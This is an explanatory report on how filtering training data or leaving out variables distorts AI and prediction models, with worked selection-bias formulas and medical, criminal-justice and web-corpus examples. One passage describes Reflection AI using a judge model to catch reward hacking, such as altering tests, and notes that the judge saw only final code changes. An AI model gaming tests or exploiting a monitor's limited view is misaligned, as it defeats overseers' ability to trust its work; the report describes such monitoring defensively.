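# Removing information from AI systems: what filtered data hides, and how to check

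## What can be removed from an AI system's information, and when removal misleads it

According to Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), commonly used web text filters would have removed 80 to 88% of the mathematics, programming and science text that the company chose for training its language model Beam. To keep that text, the company sorted its web pages by subject and built separate filters for each.

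Information pruning means removing data, variables or context before an AI system learns from or acts on them. The phrase is descriptive, not an established technical term. "Pruning" on its own usually means removing weights (the learned numbers) from a neural network, which is a different subject. "Data pruning" is an established term for choosing a smaller training set. The method in *Data Pruning by Information Maximization* (2025), for example, looks for examples that are individually informative and do not repeat each other. *SHarP* (2026) uses "pruning" to mean removing modules from an agent's harness, the software around a model that does jobs such as fetching evidence for it. This is meant to reduce the number of tokens used, which are the word fragments that language models read and write.

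Removing data is often a good idea. *Beyond neural scaling laws* (2022) contains a calculation for an idealised case, a very simple classifier that learns from a teacher's labels. Each new example rules out some of the solutions that fitted all the earlier examples, and the share it rules out measures its information. Discarding uninformative examples raises the information per remaining example, which approaches a limit of about 1.4 bits as pruning gets more aggressive. In real corpora, however, the uninformative items are not labelled, so a filter has to estimate which ones they are.

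### Five places where removal happens

The earliest removal happens before anyone filters the data, when a hospital or website records some cases and not others. *A Practical Upper Bound on Selection Bias Effects in Medical Prediction Models* (Liu, Wang and Altman, 2026) gives the example of the Epic Sepsis Model, which predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Its developers trained it on data from just three healthcare systems. Hospitals across the United States then used it, and critics later faulted it for generalising poorly.

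A developer decides which variables to keep from the records. In an example that Liu and colleagues use, a model predicts heart disease from age, sex and diabetes but never receives depressive disorder, which is also in the records. This removes the same variable for every patient without removing any patients from the data.

Developers of language and image models choose which documents or images go into the training corpus, as with Beam's web pages. An agent, an AI system that takes a series of actions towards a goal (running commands, sending mail), also learns from its own runs, which are complete attempts at a task. Developers train on some runs and discard others. Reflection AI set deadlines that varied with the task and discarded the runs that missed them. The median run took about 12 minutes, and roughly 2% took more than an hour.

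Finally, a system at work can only use the information it is given. During Beam's training, Reflection AI had a separate model check Beam's programming solutions for reward hacking, which is getting a high training score in a way the designers did not intend, such as by altering the tests. The judge received the final code change but not the steps that led to it, although the company monitored Beam's written reasoning by other means. Long-running agents also lose information through context compaction, which replaces the earlier conversation with a summary.

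### What a developer now filters, and why

Developers usually remove data for reasons of quality, cost, privacy, law and safety, and Reflection AI acted on all five. It removed web pages that scored low on quality, PDFs many thousands of pages long (which were usually poor and wasted computing time), sensitive personal information, code files with restrictive licences, and "not safe for work" content. It also removed data to keep its tests honest, a reason that is rarely listed. It excluded every document that contained at least 30% of the distinct 13-token sequences in any test item, so that Beam could not learn the answers in advance.

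The company did fairly little about safety at this stage and put off filtering for individual harms until future models. Anthropic has gone further in experiments, using a classifier to find and remove potentially harmful information from the training data and then training models from scratch on the rest. It argues that removing such knowledge from a trained model is hard, and that existing methods struggle to do it without impairing other abilities.

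Most of these filters act on the data for pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from a large corpus (23.8 trillion tokens in Beam's case). Fine-tuning is a later, smaller stage that adjusts the pretrained model. Fine-tuning, or a document that a user gives the finished system, can restore information that a pretraining filter removed.

A filter is any rule or model that decides which items stay. A blocklist filter removes anything that contains a listed word or comes from a listed site. A classifier filter uses a trained model to score each item and removes those whose scores fall past a threshold the developer chooses. For example, Reflection AI converted PDFs to text with a model that also gave a confidence score for its output, and dropped every document whose average confidence was below 0.8.

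Any threshold wrongly removes some items, meaning items that do not fit the filter's stated purpose. These errors can be measured as a share of all clean items or as a share of the items flagged, and quoting only the lower figure makes the filter look better. Reflection AI built a detector for pages on which the text-conversion model had got stuck repeating itself. The detector flagged only 0.06% of clean pages, but because the fault was rare, those pages made up about one in ten of all the pages it flagged (a precision of 89.5%).

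The keep rate is the share of items of a given kind that a filter lets through. The table's keep rates are calculated from the token counts Reflection AI published for its web text. They exclude non-English pages and use the text left after Reflection AI removed duplicates as the starting total.

| Web text | Before filtering (trillion tokens) | After filtering (trillion tokens) | Keep rate |
|---|---|---|---|
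| Mathematics | 0.552 | 0.303 | 54.9% |
| Code | 1.167 | 0.458 | 39.2% |
| Other science and engineering | 3.992 | 2.291 | 57.4% |
| Other English | 46.956 | 6.691 | 14.2% |
| All | 52.666 | 9.743 | 18.5% |

### The selection formula

Keep rates determine what the remaining data look like. The odds of a kind of case are the number of cases of that kind divided by the number of all the others, and a filter changes them like this:

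odds after filtering = odds before × (keep rate of that kind ÷ keep rate of the rest)

Suppose a dataset has *A* cases of one kind and *B* other cases, and a filter keeps a fraction *a* of the first group and a fraction *b* of the second. Then *aA* and *bB* cases remain, and their ratio is (*A* ÷ *B*) × (*a* ÷ *b*).

If 100 of 1,000 cases are dangerous, and a filter keeps 10% of the dangerous cases and 90% of the others, 10 dangerous cases and 810 others remain. The filter multiplies the odds that a case is dangerous by the ratio of the two keep rates, which is 1/9, so the odds fall from 1/9 to 1/81. Dangerous cases make up 10% of the cases in the world but only 1.2% of the training data, and no one could detect this difference from the remaining 820 cases alone.

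Only the ratio of the keep rates affects the odds. A filter that discards 99% of everything at random leaves the odds unchanged, apart from chance variation, while a light filter that removes almost entirely one kind of case can change them a great deal. A kind of text can even lose nearly half its volume and still become a larger share of the pool. In the table's science and engineering row, Reflection AI removed about 43% of that text but kept only 15.3% of the rest of the web text, so the share of science and engineering rose from 7.6% to 23.5% of the pool. Working out how a filter changed a subject's share therefore also requires the keep rate of everything else.

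### Harmless removal, gaps and false beliefs

Removal is harmless when it has nothing to do with what the system is supposed to learn. *Sensitivity analysis of selection bias* covers the textbook case, in which the chance of staying in the data is unrelated to both the predictor and the outcome. The estimate is then unbiased, and the smaller sample only makes it less certain. The paper also gives a real example that comes close, about whether smokers were less likely to have a proctoscopic examination. The odds ratio (where 1 means no association) was 0.76 among people who consented to the linking of their health records and 0.69 in the full data, so leaving out the others shifted the estimate slightly. For the association to reverse, smoking and having the examination would each have had to multiply the odds of taking part by about 0.37 or less, which the researchers thought unlikely.

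A gap leaves the system with no basis for a judgement, because the cases or facts it would need are missing. Sometimes creating a gap is the purpose, as in the Anthropic experiments. In other settings, a gap is a problem because it doesn't show in the output. For example, a medical prediction model returns a number for every patient, including patients of a kind that never appeared in its training data.

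A system with a false belief has learned a wrong rule and applies it with confidence. The choice of which cases to record can create such a belief. *Probabilistic Approaches to Better Quantifying the Results of Epidemiologic Studies* re-examines a possible example, an old study of coffee and pancreatic cancer. MacMahon and colleagues compared cancer patients with other patients whom the same physicians had admitted to hospital. Illness may have already led those other patients to drink less coffee. If so, the comparison group drank abnormally little, which made the cancer patients' ordinary coffee drinking look like a risk.

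The size of such an error follows from the selection formula, applied once to the sick and once to the healthy. In the notation of *Quantifying selection bias due to unobserved patients in pharmacoepidemiologic studies*, the observed odds ratio equals the true one multiplied by

(*S* of exposed sick × *S* of unexposed healthy) ÷ (*S* of unexposed sick × *S* of exposed healthy)

where *S* is the chance that a person of that type enters the data. To take invented numbers, suppose that healthy coffee drinkers are half as likely to enter as healthy people who drink none, and that coffee makes no difference to whether cancer patients enter. The factor is then 2. Coffee that does nothing at all appears to double the odds of cancer, and collecting more data in the same way only makes the wrong answer more precise.

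False beliefs are harder to catch than gaps because the usual test data tend to pass through the same filter. A model that calls every case safe is right on 98.8% of the 820 cases left after filtering. On the original 1,000, it is right 90% of the time and misses every dangerous case.

Zewen Liu (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, measured a similar effect from undersampling, a common practice in which developers discard common cases until the rare ones make up half the data. Across five public datasets and two types of model, the average gap between predicted probabilities and actual frequencies rose from 0.052 to 0.186. The scores that practitioners normally watch hardly changed. F1, which combines the share of rare cases a model catches with the share of its alarms that are correct, improved from 0.530 to 0.555. The largest increase in the gap, from 0.008 to 0.395, was on a dataset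 with 70 common cases for each rare one, but undersampling left only about 50 training examples there, and a control experiment indicated that the small sample caused most of the increase. On another dataset, where enough examples remained, the gap still rose from 0.022 to 0.123.

The direct way to find out what a filter did to a model is to train paired models, which differ only in whether their training data was filtered. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance* did this with models of 6.9 billion parameters, trained from scratch on 550 billion tokens. It trained a baseline on the unfiltered text and the other models on what remained of that text after filtering, and kept nearly all other settings identical. Any difference between such models is therefore very likely due to the filter.

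Training a second model the size of Beam just for comparison takes a lot of resources, so developers compare small models and extrapolate. This is risky because the best filter can depend on the size of the model. Reflection AI sorted its English web text into twenty quality tiers and tested how many to keep. The smallest models did best on the top three tiers, and the largest test models did best on the top six. Beam was going to be larger still, so the company erred on the side of breadth and kept nine, three times as many as the tests on the smallest models favored.

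### Correcting for a known keep rate

If the keep rates are known and none of them is zero, the distortion can be undone by weighting. Cortes, Mohri and colleagues (2008), in *Sample Selection Bias Correction Theory*, prove that it is enough to give each remaining item the weight

overall keep rate ÷ keep rate of that kind of item

and to count errors on it accordingly. The training error then equals, on average, the error on unfiltered data. The overall keep rate is the same for every item, so in practice one can simply divide by the item's own keep rate. In the running example each dangerous case counts 1 ÷ 0.1 = 10 times and each other case 1 ÷ 0.9 ≈ 1.11 times, which brings back the original 100 and 900. *Contextualizing selection bias in Mendelian randomization* (2018) puts the idea in terms of people: someone who had a 20% chance of selection stands for themselves and for four similar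 people whom the researchers missed.

When Reflection AI tested its detector of repeated text, faulty pages were too rare for a plain random sample. The company therefore picked more of the risky pages, then weighted each page by the inverse of its chance of selection. It could do this because it had set those chances itself.

After undersampling, a developer can correct the model's output without changing the training. *Using Platt's scaling for calibration after undersampling* (2024) restates a formula that Dal Pozzolo and colleagues derived from Bayes' rule. If the developer kept all the rare cases and a share *k* of the common ones, and the model gives a probability *p* for the rare outcome, the corrected probability is *pk* ÷ (1 − *p* + *pk*). With *k* = 1/70, a prediction of 50% becomes 1.4%. This correction inverts the selection formula. It would be exact if the model were otherwise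 perfect, so in practice it is approximate. It also assumes that the filter changed only how many cases of each kind there are. Zewen Liu found that the correction fails for SMOTE, which adds synthetic rare cases, because SMOTE also changes what the rare cases look like. The same problem should arise with a text filter that removes the bluntest documents on a subject and keeps the euphemistic ones, since no single keep rate describes its effect on that subject.

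Weighting becomes unreliable well before a keep rate reaches zero. When ten surviving dangerous cases stand in for a hundred, each counts as ten, including any that are unusual or mislabelled. *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers* (2021) describes weighting as reducing bias but increasing variance, and *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) cites work in which errors became excessively large under severe selection. Small mistakes in the keep rates do less harm. Cortes and colleagues show that for some families of learning algorithms, including support vector regression, the resulting change in error is at most a constant times the distance between the right weights and the wrong ones.

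Often nobody knows the keep rates, especially for removal that happened at recording. Liu and colleagues offer a partial solution for medical data. They weight by the causes of selection they can observe in the wider population, such as income, and assume the least favourable value for those they cannot. This gives an upper limit on how badly the model could do. But the method still requires common support, meaning that every kind of patient in the population had some chance of entering the data.

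Every weighting scheme requires keep rates above zero. When a keep rate is zero, the weight would be 1 ÷ 0, and there is no item left to apply it to. More fundamentally, different original datasets can produce the same filtered data. If a filter removes every dangerous case and keeps all 900 others, the developer has the same 900 safe cases whether there were 100 dangerous cases, 5,000, or none. Even an exact count of the missing cases would not show what they looked like. That information has to come from outside the filtered data, for example from a random sample that the developer set aside before the filter ran.

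## Leaving out a variable, or learning only from past decisions

Dropping a variable from a prediction model removes no cases, so there are no keep rates to correct for. But the model can no longer tell apart people who differ only in that variable, and it gives them all the same number. If the model is otherwise accurate, that number is

E[*Y* | *X*] = Σz E[*Y* | *X*, *z*] · *p*(*z* | *X*)

Here *Y* is the outcome, *X* is everything the model still receives, *z* is the missing variable, E means "the average of" and Σz means "add up over every value of *z*". The formula divides people who share the same *X* into groups by their value of *z*, multiplies each group's risk by its share of those people, and adds up the results.

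In this invented example, a developer leaves sex out of a court's model for predicting who will reoffend. Of 1,000 defendants with the same age and criminal record, 800 are men, half of whom reoffend, and 200 are women, a quarter of whom do. The model predicts the same risk for all of them, 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 45%, which overstates the women's risk by 20 points and understates the men's by 5. It still predicts the correct total of 450 reoffenders, so a check on the whole population would not reveal these errors. With two groups, the error for each is the other group's share of the population times the difference in risk, so the smaller group always gets the larger error.

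The shares *p*(*z* | *X*) come from the training data. In a court where half of such defendants are women, the true rate would be 37.5%, but the model would still predict 45%. A filter that changes the mix of groups, as the selection formula describes, shifts the prediction in the same way.

Dropping *z* does no harm if the groups have the same risk once *X* is known. It also changes almost nothing if *z* can be predicted almost perfectly from *X*, because one of the shares is then close to 1, but in that case the developer hasn't really removed the information.

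### The asthma rule

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a mid-1990s project that compared methods for predicting which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate. On one dataset their AUC was 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a much simpler method. (AUC is the chance that a model gives a random patient who died a higher risk than a random patient who survived, so guessing would score 0.5.) The project also tried a less accurate system that learned readable rules, one of which was that pneumonia patients with asthma have a lower risk of dying.

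The pattern in the data was real. Doctors usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the treatment there worked so well that these patients died less often than the others. Caruana (2017) adds in *Transparent ML* that people with asthma often seek care sooner. But the project's goal was to predict risk before anyone decided on hospital care, and the rule was badly wrong for that purpose because asthmatics are at much higher risk without hospital care.

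The missing *z* was the care that each patient received. The dataset that Caruana and colleagues later re-examined has 46 variables, covering medical history, physical examination, laboratory tests and chest X-rays, but not treatment. To use invented rates, suppose 5% of asthmatics die with intensive care and 30% die without it, and doctors give it to 95% of them. The death rate for asthmatics in the records is then 0.95 × 5% + 0.05 × 30% = 6.25%, well below the 10.9% among all patients in the dataset. That rate stays low only while doctors keep treating asthmatics aggressively. If a hospital sent them home because of the prediction, their death rate would be 30%.

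Whether the model is wrong therefore depends on its use. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, calls the pneumonia model good for health insurers but says it needs repair before anyone uses it to decide on treatment. An insurer wants to know what will happen under the usual care, which is what the model predicts.

The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the asthma pattern too. They could have fixed that, but they had no way to find out what else the networks had learned. If pregnant women had also received aggressive treatment, for example, the networks might have recommended sending them home. The researchers instead chose logistic regression, in which they could see the weight on asthma and easily change it.

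About twenty years later, Caruana and colleagues returned to the problem with a model that is accurate and readable. For each variable, a graph shows how many points each value adds to or subtracts from the patient's risk score. A few heat maps do the same for pairs of variables, and the model sums the points. On 14,199 patients its AUC was 0.857, slightly better than random forests (0.846), which are much harder to read. The graphs showed the asthma effect and two others that the 1990s project had missed. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also seemed to protect patients, probably for similar reasons. According to AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the old neural network had probably learned the chest pain pattern too, but nobody noticed because the rule system had produced no rule about it.

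The heart rate graph showed that different information had been removed. It was flat between 40 and 120 beats a minute because no patient had a recorded heart rate in that range. Whoever recorded the data had entered 0 for the 91% of patients whose heart rate was normal or not measured.

To repair the asthma graph, developers can either set it to zero or have an expert redraw it so that asthma raises the predicted risk. Setting it to zero gives a patient with asthma the same predicted risk as an otherwise similar patient without it, which is still too low. Deleting the asthma column and retraining has a different effect because, as Caruana and colleagues warn, retraining changes the graphs of correlated variables. Wheezing and chronic lung disease are both in the dataset, and either could take on part of asthma's false protective effect.

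The correct figure has to come from medical knowledge, because getting it from data would mean withholding care from some asthmatics. Medical knowledge was also needed to spot the asthma rule, which stood out because it contradicted what every doctor knows. A readable model gives much less protection against a wrong rule that sounds plausible.

### Removing race or sex for fairness

Some developers drop a variable because they think using it would be unfair. "Fairness through unawareness" is the idea that a model treats groups fairly as long as it never receives the variable that defines them. *Fairness Through Awareness* (2011), by Dwork and colleagues, instead asks that a system treat people similarly if they are similar in the respects that matter for the task, and working out who is similar may require knowing their group. Dropping the variable also doesn't hide the group if the remaining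 variables reveal it, as a postcode or first name often does.

Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2018), in *Algorithmic Fairness*, argue that blinding an algorithm to race may do harm. They think a preference for fairness should change how people use a prediction, not the prediction itself. A college that wants more students from a disadvantaged group still wants the strongest applicants within that group, so it needs the best available prediction for each of them. It can then admit more of them by lowering the group's threshold. In the paper's admissions example, including variables such as race increased both equity and efficiency. The argument assumes that the college is allowed to set different thresholds for different groups, but a 2023 Supreme Court ruling largely prevents US colleges from doing so by race.

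The same dispute, this time over sex, reached the Wisconsin Supreme Court in *State v. Loomis* (2016). A male defendant objected that COMPAS, a commercial risk score, took his sex into account. The court allowed it on the ground that it made the score more accurate. If women with a given record reoffend less often than men, a score that leaves out sex overstates their risk, as in the example above. Leaving out sex also doesn't answer the common objection that it is wrong to judge a person by the average of their group, because a woman's score is then based on the average of a larger group that consists mostly of men.

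### What changed when researchers took race out

The best measurements come from medicine. Kerlikowske, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of race and ethnicity on advanced breast cancer risk prediction model*, removed race and ethnicity from a model that helps decide how often a woman should have a mammogram and whether she needs extra imaging. They used data on 931,186 American women. Among women who had a mammogram every year, the model without race predicted 61% of the number of advanced cancers that occurred in Black women and 128% of the number in Asian women. With race, both figures were 100%, which is expected from a regression with a separate term for each group.

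Removing race greatly changed how the model classified Black women, but the overall AUC fell only from 0.682 to 0.677. Black women accounted for about 9% of the annual mammograms, so even a large error in their risk barely changes the overall AUC. A developer who checked only that number would have missed the effect. Of the Black women who developed advanced cancer, the model with race had placed 75.3% in the intermediate or high risk categories, and the model without it placed 47.5% there. But the model with race also put 58.5% of all Black women screened annually in those categories, against 24.1% without it. Most of the women in those categories would never develop advanced cancer, and more screening would bring some of them false alarms and needless biopsies.

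Khor, Haupt and colleagues (2023) got a more mixed result in *Racial and Ethnic Bias in Risk Prediction Models for Colorectal Cancer Recurrence*. They predicted whether cancer would return within three years of surgery in 4,230 patients in California, and flagged patients with a predicted risk of 5% or more. They chose a low threshold because missing a recurrence is far worse than doing an unnecessary test.

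| Patients | Missed recurrences, race left out | Missed recurrences, race included | False alarms, race left out | False alarms, race included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 3.1% | 7.9% | 69.1% | 64.1% |
| Black | 8.3% | 7.0% | 65.0% | 74.9% |
| Hispanic | 12.0% | 9.2% | 70.0% | 75.7% |
| Asian, Hawaiian or Pacific Islander | 10.0% | 1.6% | 64.4% | 81.9% |

Missed recurrences are given as a share of patients whose cancer returned, and false alarms as a share of patients whose cancer did not. With race included, the model missed a smaller share of recurrences in every minority group and a larger share among white patients. The gap in missed recurrences between the best and worst groups narrowed from 8.9 to 7.6 points, a change well within the statistical uncertainty. The gap in false alarms grew from 5.6 to 17.8 points, which is much harder to explain by chance.

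Khor and colleagues rightly conclude that including race made the model fairer on several measures. Without race, the model overestimated risk for low-risk Black patients and underestimated it for high-risk ones, and including race largely corrected this. But on their measure of overall clinical benefit, the model without race was slightly better for both Black and white patients. Accuracy fell in every group when the researchers built a separate model for each, probably because some groups were small (490 patients in the Asian, Hawaiian or Pacific Islander group).

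Race can also matter because it changes what another variable means. In *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities* (2024), Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson studied family history of colorectal cancer among 77,836 adults in the southeastern United States. Black participants were less likely than white participants to report a family history (5.9% against 8.4%), although they developed the cancer more often. A reported history raised the odds of cancer by 74% for white participants but made no measurable difference for Black participants. The likely reason is that many Black participants with affected relatives didn't know about them, so not reporting a history was weaker evidence of low risk. A model without race has to give family history the same weight for everyone. Adding race raised the Black share of the half of participants with the highest predicted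 risk from 66.1% to 74.4%.

Another study, *Risk prediction of advanced colorectal neoplasia varies by race*, illustrates why a variable with no average effect may still be unsafe to drop. The odds ratio for race was 1.08, far from statistically significant, and the automatic procedure for choosing variables left race out until the researchers forced it in. But when they built separate models for European Americans and African Americans, the models had only two predictors in common. Family history was in the model for European Americans but not the one for African Americans, much as Zink and colleagues' work would suggest. The estimates are imprecise, however.

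### The case for taking the variable out

This doesn't show that race belongs in medical models in general. Zink and colleagues write that some race adjustments rest on dubious data or racially biased beliefs, and that people have mistaken the effects of social conditions for biological differences. Race is a social category, and where it predicts illness it usually stands in for something else, such as poverty, poor access to care or, in their own study, badly recorded family history. A hospital that asked every patient carefully about their relatives would have less need for the race term, and keeping the term can make the underlying problem easier to ignore.

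The effect of including race also depends on how the score is used. In the breast cancer model, a high score leads to more screening, so raising Black women's scores gives them more care. In lending or bail, a high risk score leads to refusal. If past discrimination has made one group poorer and therefore more likely to default, an accurate model that includes race will deny that group more loans and help to keep it poor. Making the model more accurate would not prevent this, because the harm comes from predicting the defaults correctly.

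It can be hard to judge whether leaving out a variable helps or harms patients. Several institutions have stopped using race in the equations that estimate how well the kidneys filter blood. Khor and colleagues cite studies in which the equation without race underestimated filtration in Black patients compared with white patients. An underestimate makes the kidneys look worse than they are, which may get a patient specialist treatment earlier but may also lead a doctor to cut the dose of a useful drug.

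Leaving out a variable can also improve predictions of the true outcome. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, prove this for models that predict a recorded stand-in for the outcome people care about, such as arrests in place of crimes. Let *Y* be the true outcome, *Y*′ the recorded one, *Z* the variable in question and *X* the rest. If *Z* enters the prediction linearly, the developer should drop it when Cov(*Y*, *Z* | *X*) and Cov(*Y*′, *Z* | *X*) have opposite signs on average. This means that, on average among people with the same *X*, a higher *Z* goes with more of the recorded outcome but less of the true one, or the reverse.

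Policing could easily produce this. Suppose two people each had two arrests last year (the numbers are again invented). Police make an arrest for half of all offences where the first person lives, and for one in ten where the second lives. So the first probably committed about 4 offences and the second about 20. Suppose that next year both move halfway back towards an average of 8. They will commit 6 and 14 offences, and police will arrest them about 3 times and 1.4 times. A model given the neighbourhood correctly predicts more arrests for the first person, and a judge who reads this as a prediction of crime will rank the two the wrong way round. A model without the neighbourhood gives them the same score, which is also wrong, but less so.

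Zanger-Tishler and colleagues tested this on 25,918 felony arrests. They simulated the crimes because nobody can observe those that police never hear about. The model without location did better whenever they assumed that, among people of the same age and arrest record, those arrested in heavily policed areas offend less. It did worse when they assumed that those people offend more, by a large enough margin. They could not tell from the data which assumption was right.

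Their second test used medical data that included a measure of the true outcome. The models decided who should get extra care by predicting patients' future medical costs as a stand-in for need. Black patients tend to cost less than equally sick white patients because they have less access to care. A model given only current health data found more patients who went on to have at least three chronic diseases than a model also given demographics and past spending. It also enrolled more Black patients, whatever the size of the programme.

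Kleinberg and Zanger-Tishler therefore disagree less than they seem to. Keeping every useful variable is good advice if the records measure the outcome that matters. A diagnosis of advanced breast cancer comes close to doing so, but arrests and medical bills are much poorer measures. This also weakens the argument for using sex in court risk scores, because if police are less likely to arrest a woman than a man for the same conduct, part of the apparent difference in risk comes from policing.

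### Outcomes known only for those let through

Sometimes an earlier decision leaves the outcome missing for a large part of the population. *The Selective Labels Problem*, a 2017 paper by Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, uses the example of bail. A court finds out whether a defendant returns for trial only if the judge released them. Lenders have the same problem, since they see repayments only on the loans they made.

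Accuracy on the recorded cases can then be very misleading. Imagine 100 defendants who look identical on paper. The judge sees which of them came to court with their family and releases 40 on that basis. Of those 40, 4 fail to return. Of the other 60, 30 would have failed to return if released. A model trained on the records learns a risk of 10%, and a test on the 40 recorded cases confirms it. If the court relies on the model and releases everyone, 34 of the 100 will fail to return. The missing variable and the missing outcomes make each other worse here, because the judge used information the model lacks to decide whom to release, and the model could learn only from the outcomes of those released.

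Some of these errors are harder to check than others. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls working on a model for small loans. He could look up whether a borrower had repaid when the model rejected a loan that a loan officer had approved, but he had no repayment record when the model approved a loan that the officer had refused. These latter cases matter most to a lender who hopes to reach more people.

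In medicine, missing data may be hard to notice because developers often treat patients who never had a test as if they did not have the disease. If doctors test one group less often, the data will show that group as healthier than it is, and the model will learn this error.

*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) explains that standard corrections for sample selection, such as weighting, often fail here even if the records contain everything the decision-makers saw. If judges consistently detain a certain kind of defendant, that kind has a keep rate of zero, which makes weighting impossible.

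Lakkaraju and colleagues propose a test that they call contraction, which takes advantage of the fact that some judges are more lenient than others. It requires that courts assign cases to judges more or less at random, so that every judge sees a similar mix of defendants. It works like this, with invented numbers:

1. Take the most lenient judge, who released 90 of 100 defendants. The outcomes of those 90 are on record.
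2. To test the model at a release rate of 70%, rank the 90 by the model's predicted risk and remove the 20 with the highest risk.
3. Count how many of the remaining 70 failed to return. If it was 7, the failure rate is 7 per 100 defendants.
4. Compare this with a stricter judge who released 70 of 100. If 10 of those failed to return, the model did better at the same release rate.

This comparison uses only real outcomes, so nobody has to guess what the detained defendants would have done. However, the method cannot test release rates higher than the most lenient judge's. It also leaves out the 10 defendants whom even that judge detained. If the model would have released some of them, its true failure rate could differ from the estimate.

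More recent work limits how large that uncertainty can be. D'Amour explains results by Ben-Michael and colleagues (2025), who consider a trial that randomly decides whether a human decision-maker gets advice from an AI system. The trial can measure exactly how the advice changes the balance between wrong approvals and wrong refusals, even though nobody observes the wrong refusals. This works because both groups in the trial contain the same share of good borrowers, apart from chance. If the officers with advice approve 5 more good borrowers per 100 applicants, they must have wrongly refused 5 fewer.

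A system that would decide alone is harder to assess. Its performance can only be placed within a range. With a single group of human decision-makers, the width of that range is proportional to the share of applicants whom the humans refused but the system would approve. If that share is 10%, the system could add anywhere from 0 to 10 defaults per 100 applicants. A system meant to find many good borrowers among the rejected is therefore harder to evaluate than one that mostly agrees with the loan officers. Using both halves of the trial narrows the range. Lenders can also observe the missing outcomes directly by approving a random sample of the applicants they would otherwise refuse.

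### Questions that decide whether a variable may go

A developer who is thinking of dropping a variable should be able to answer these questions, roughly in this order.

1. **What will people do with the prediction?** If it will influence treatment, release or lending, the developer needs to know how people made that decision in the past, and whether the records include it. If they don't, the model may be unsafe with or without the variable.
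2. **Do the records show the outcome that matters?** If they contain only a stand-in, it's better to collect the real outcome, even for a small sample, and compare the models on that. If that is impossible, the choice rests on assumptions about how the stand-in arises, and the developer should write them down.
3. **Does the variable still matter once the others are known?** The test is to compare predicted with actual outcomes within each group, and to check whether any other variable means something different from one group to the next. Overall AUC can't answer this.
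4. **What does the variable stand in for?** If someone can measure the cause directly, the developer should add that measurement first and then test again whether the variable is still needed.
5. **Who bears each kind of error?** Dropping a variable usually moves missed cases and false alarms from one group to another. Whether that is an improvement depends on what a missed case and a false alarm cost the people concerned, and no statistic decides it.
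6. **Can the variable stay in the test data?** US law, for instance, forbids lenders to base credit decisions on race or sex. Where a variable must leave the model but the developer may still hold it, it should remain available for checking the results, because without it nobody can calculate the errors by group.

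## Finding which groups a text or image filter removes

To find out whether a filter removes some people's text or images more than others', researchers need a stand-in for group membership, because a web page rarely states who wrote it, whereas a hospital record includes the patient's race or sex. The stand-in can be the words in a caption, the dialect of a page or the wealth of the area it comes from. Researchers can use it to estimate the filter's keep rate for each group, then use the selection formula to calculate how that group's share of the data changes.

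The filters rely on stand-ins too. None of the common ones measures harm or quality directly, and each makes its own kind of mistake.

| Filter | What it measures | What it tends to remove wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| Blocklist | Whether a page contains a listed word or comes from a listed site | Medical, legal and political text that uses the word; harmless pages on a listed site |
| Toxicity classifier | How much a text resembles posts that people labelled abusive | Some dialects, reclaimed slurs, blunt medical descriptions |
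| Quality classifier | How much a text resembles a reference set of "good" text, such as Wikipedia | Good writing on other subjects or in a less formal style |
| Image-text similarity score | How well a caption fits its image, according to a trained model | Correct pairs of a kind that the model knows poorly |
| Example score | How easy or hard an example is for a model trained briefly on the same data | Whole classes in which most examples are easy, or most are hard |

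### Blocklists and toxicity classifiers

The best-known evidence on blocklists concerns C4, a public corpus of English web text. Its creators dropped every page that contained any word from a list others had compiled to keep "bad" words out of a search engine's suggestions. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) compared C4 with a version made using every filter except this one.

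The list removed 30 million of 395 million pages, or 7.6%, but those pages held 21% of the tokens. The average removed page was more than three times as long as the average page that stayed. One likely reason is that a long page, whatever its subject, has more chances to contain a listed word.

Dodge and colleagues took a random sample of 100,000 removed pages and sorted them by vocabulary into 50 clusters. Only 16 clusters, with 31% of the pages, were largely sexual. Others dealt with science, medicine, law or politics. The filter plainly removed a lot of ordinary text, though some of the remaining 69% may have been removed as intended, since its creators also wanted to exclude hateful and obscene language.

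Of the identity terms the researchers checked, those for sexual orientation were the most likely to be on a page that the list removed. The researchers then read a sample of 50 removed pages that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay". They found that 22% of the pages mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" were neither offensive nor sexual. By its own standard, the list was right to remove most of the pages, but it also wrongly removed a substantial minority, including some on same-sex marriage.

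The largest differences were between dialects. Dodge and colleagues used a model to classify each page by the variety of English it most resembled. The blocklist removed 42% of pages in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those in white-aligned English. It therefore kept 58% of African American English pages and 93.8% of white-aligned ones. By the selection formula, the odds of a page being in African American rather than white-aligned English fell by 38%, since 0.58 ÷ 0.938 is about 0.62.

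The blocklist explains little of the scarcity of African American English in C4. The dialect made up 0.07% of the corpus, and the same formula, worked backwards from the removal rates, gives a share of only about 0.11% without the blocklist, so most of the scarcity must have other causes. The web itself may contain few such pages, and C4's other rules may have removed many of them (one rule kept only pages that a language detector scored as English with at least 99% probability). The dialect model may also have missed some, since it was trained on tweets, not web pages. A developer who dropped the blocklist for the sake of fairness would still have a corpus with almost no African American English.

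Dodge and colleagues recommended against using blocklists on web data, but developers kept using them. *Towards a Cleaner Document-Oriented Multilingual Crawled Corpus* (2022) describes a corpus whose adult filter starts from a site list that schools normally use to control internet access. The list's adult section has about 3.7 million entries, including social networks and other sites where users post their own content. A rule based on this list can therefore remove a harmless page because of what other people posted on the same site.

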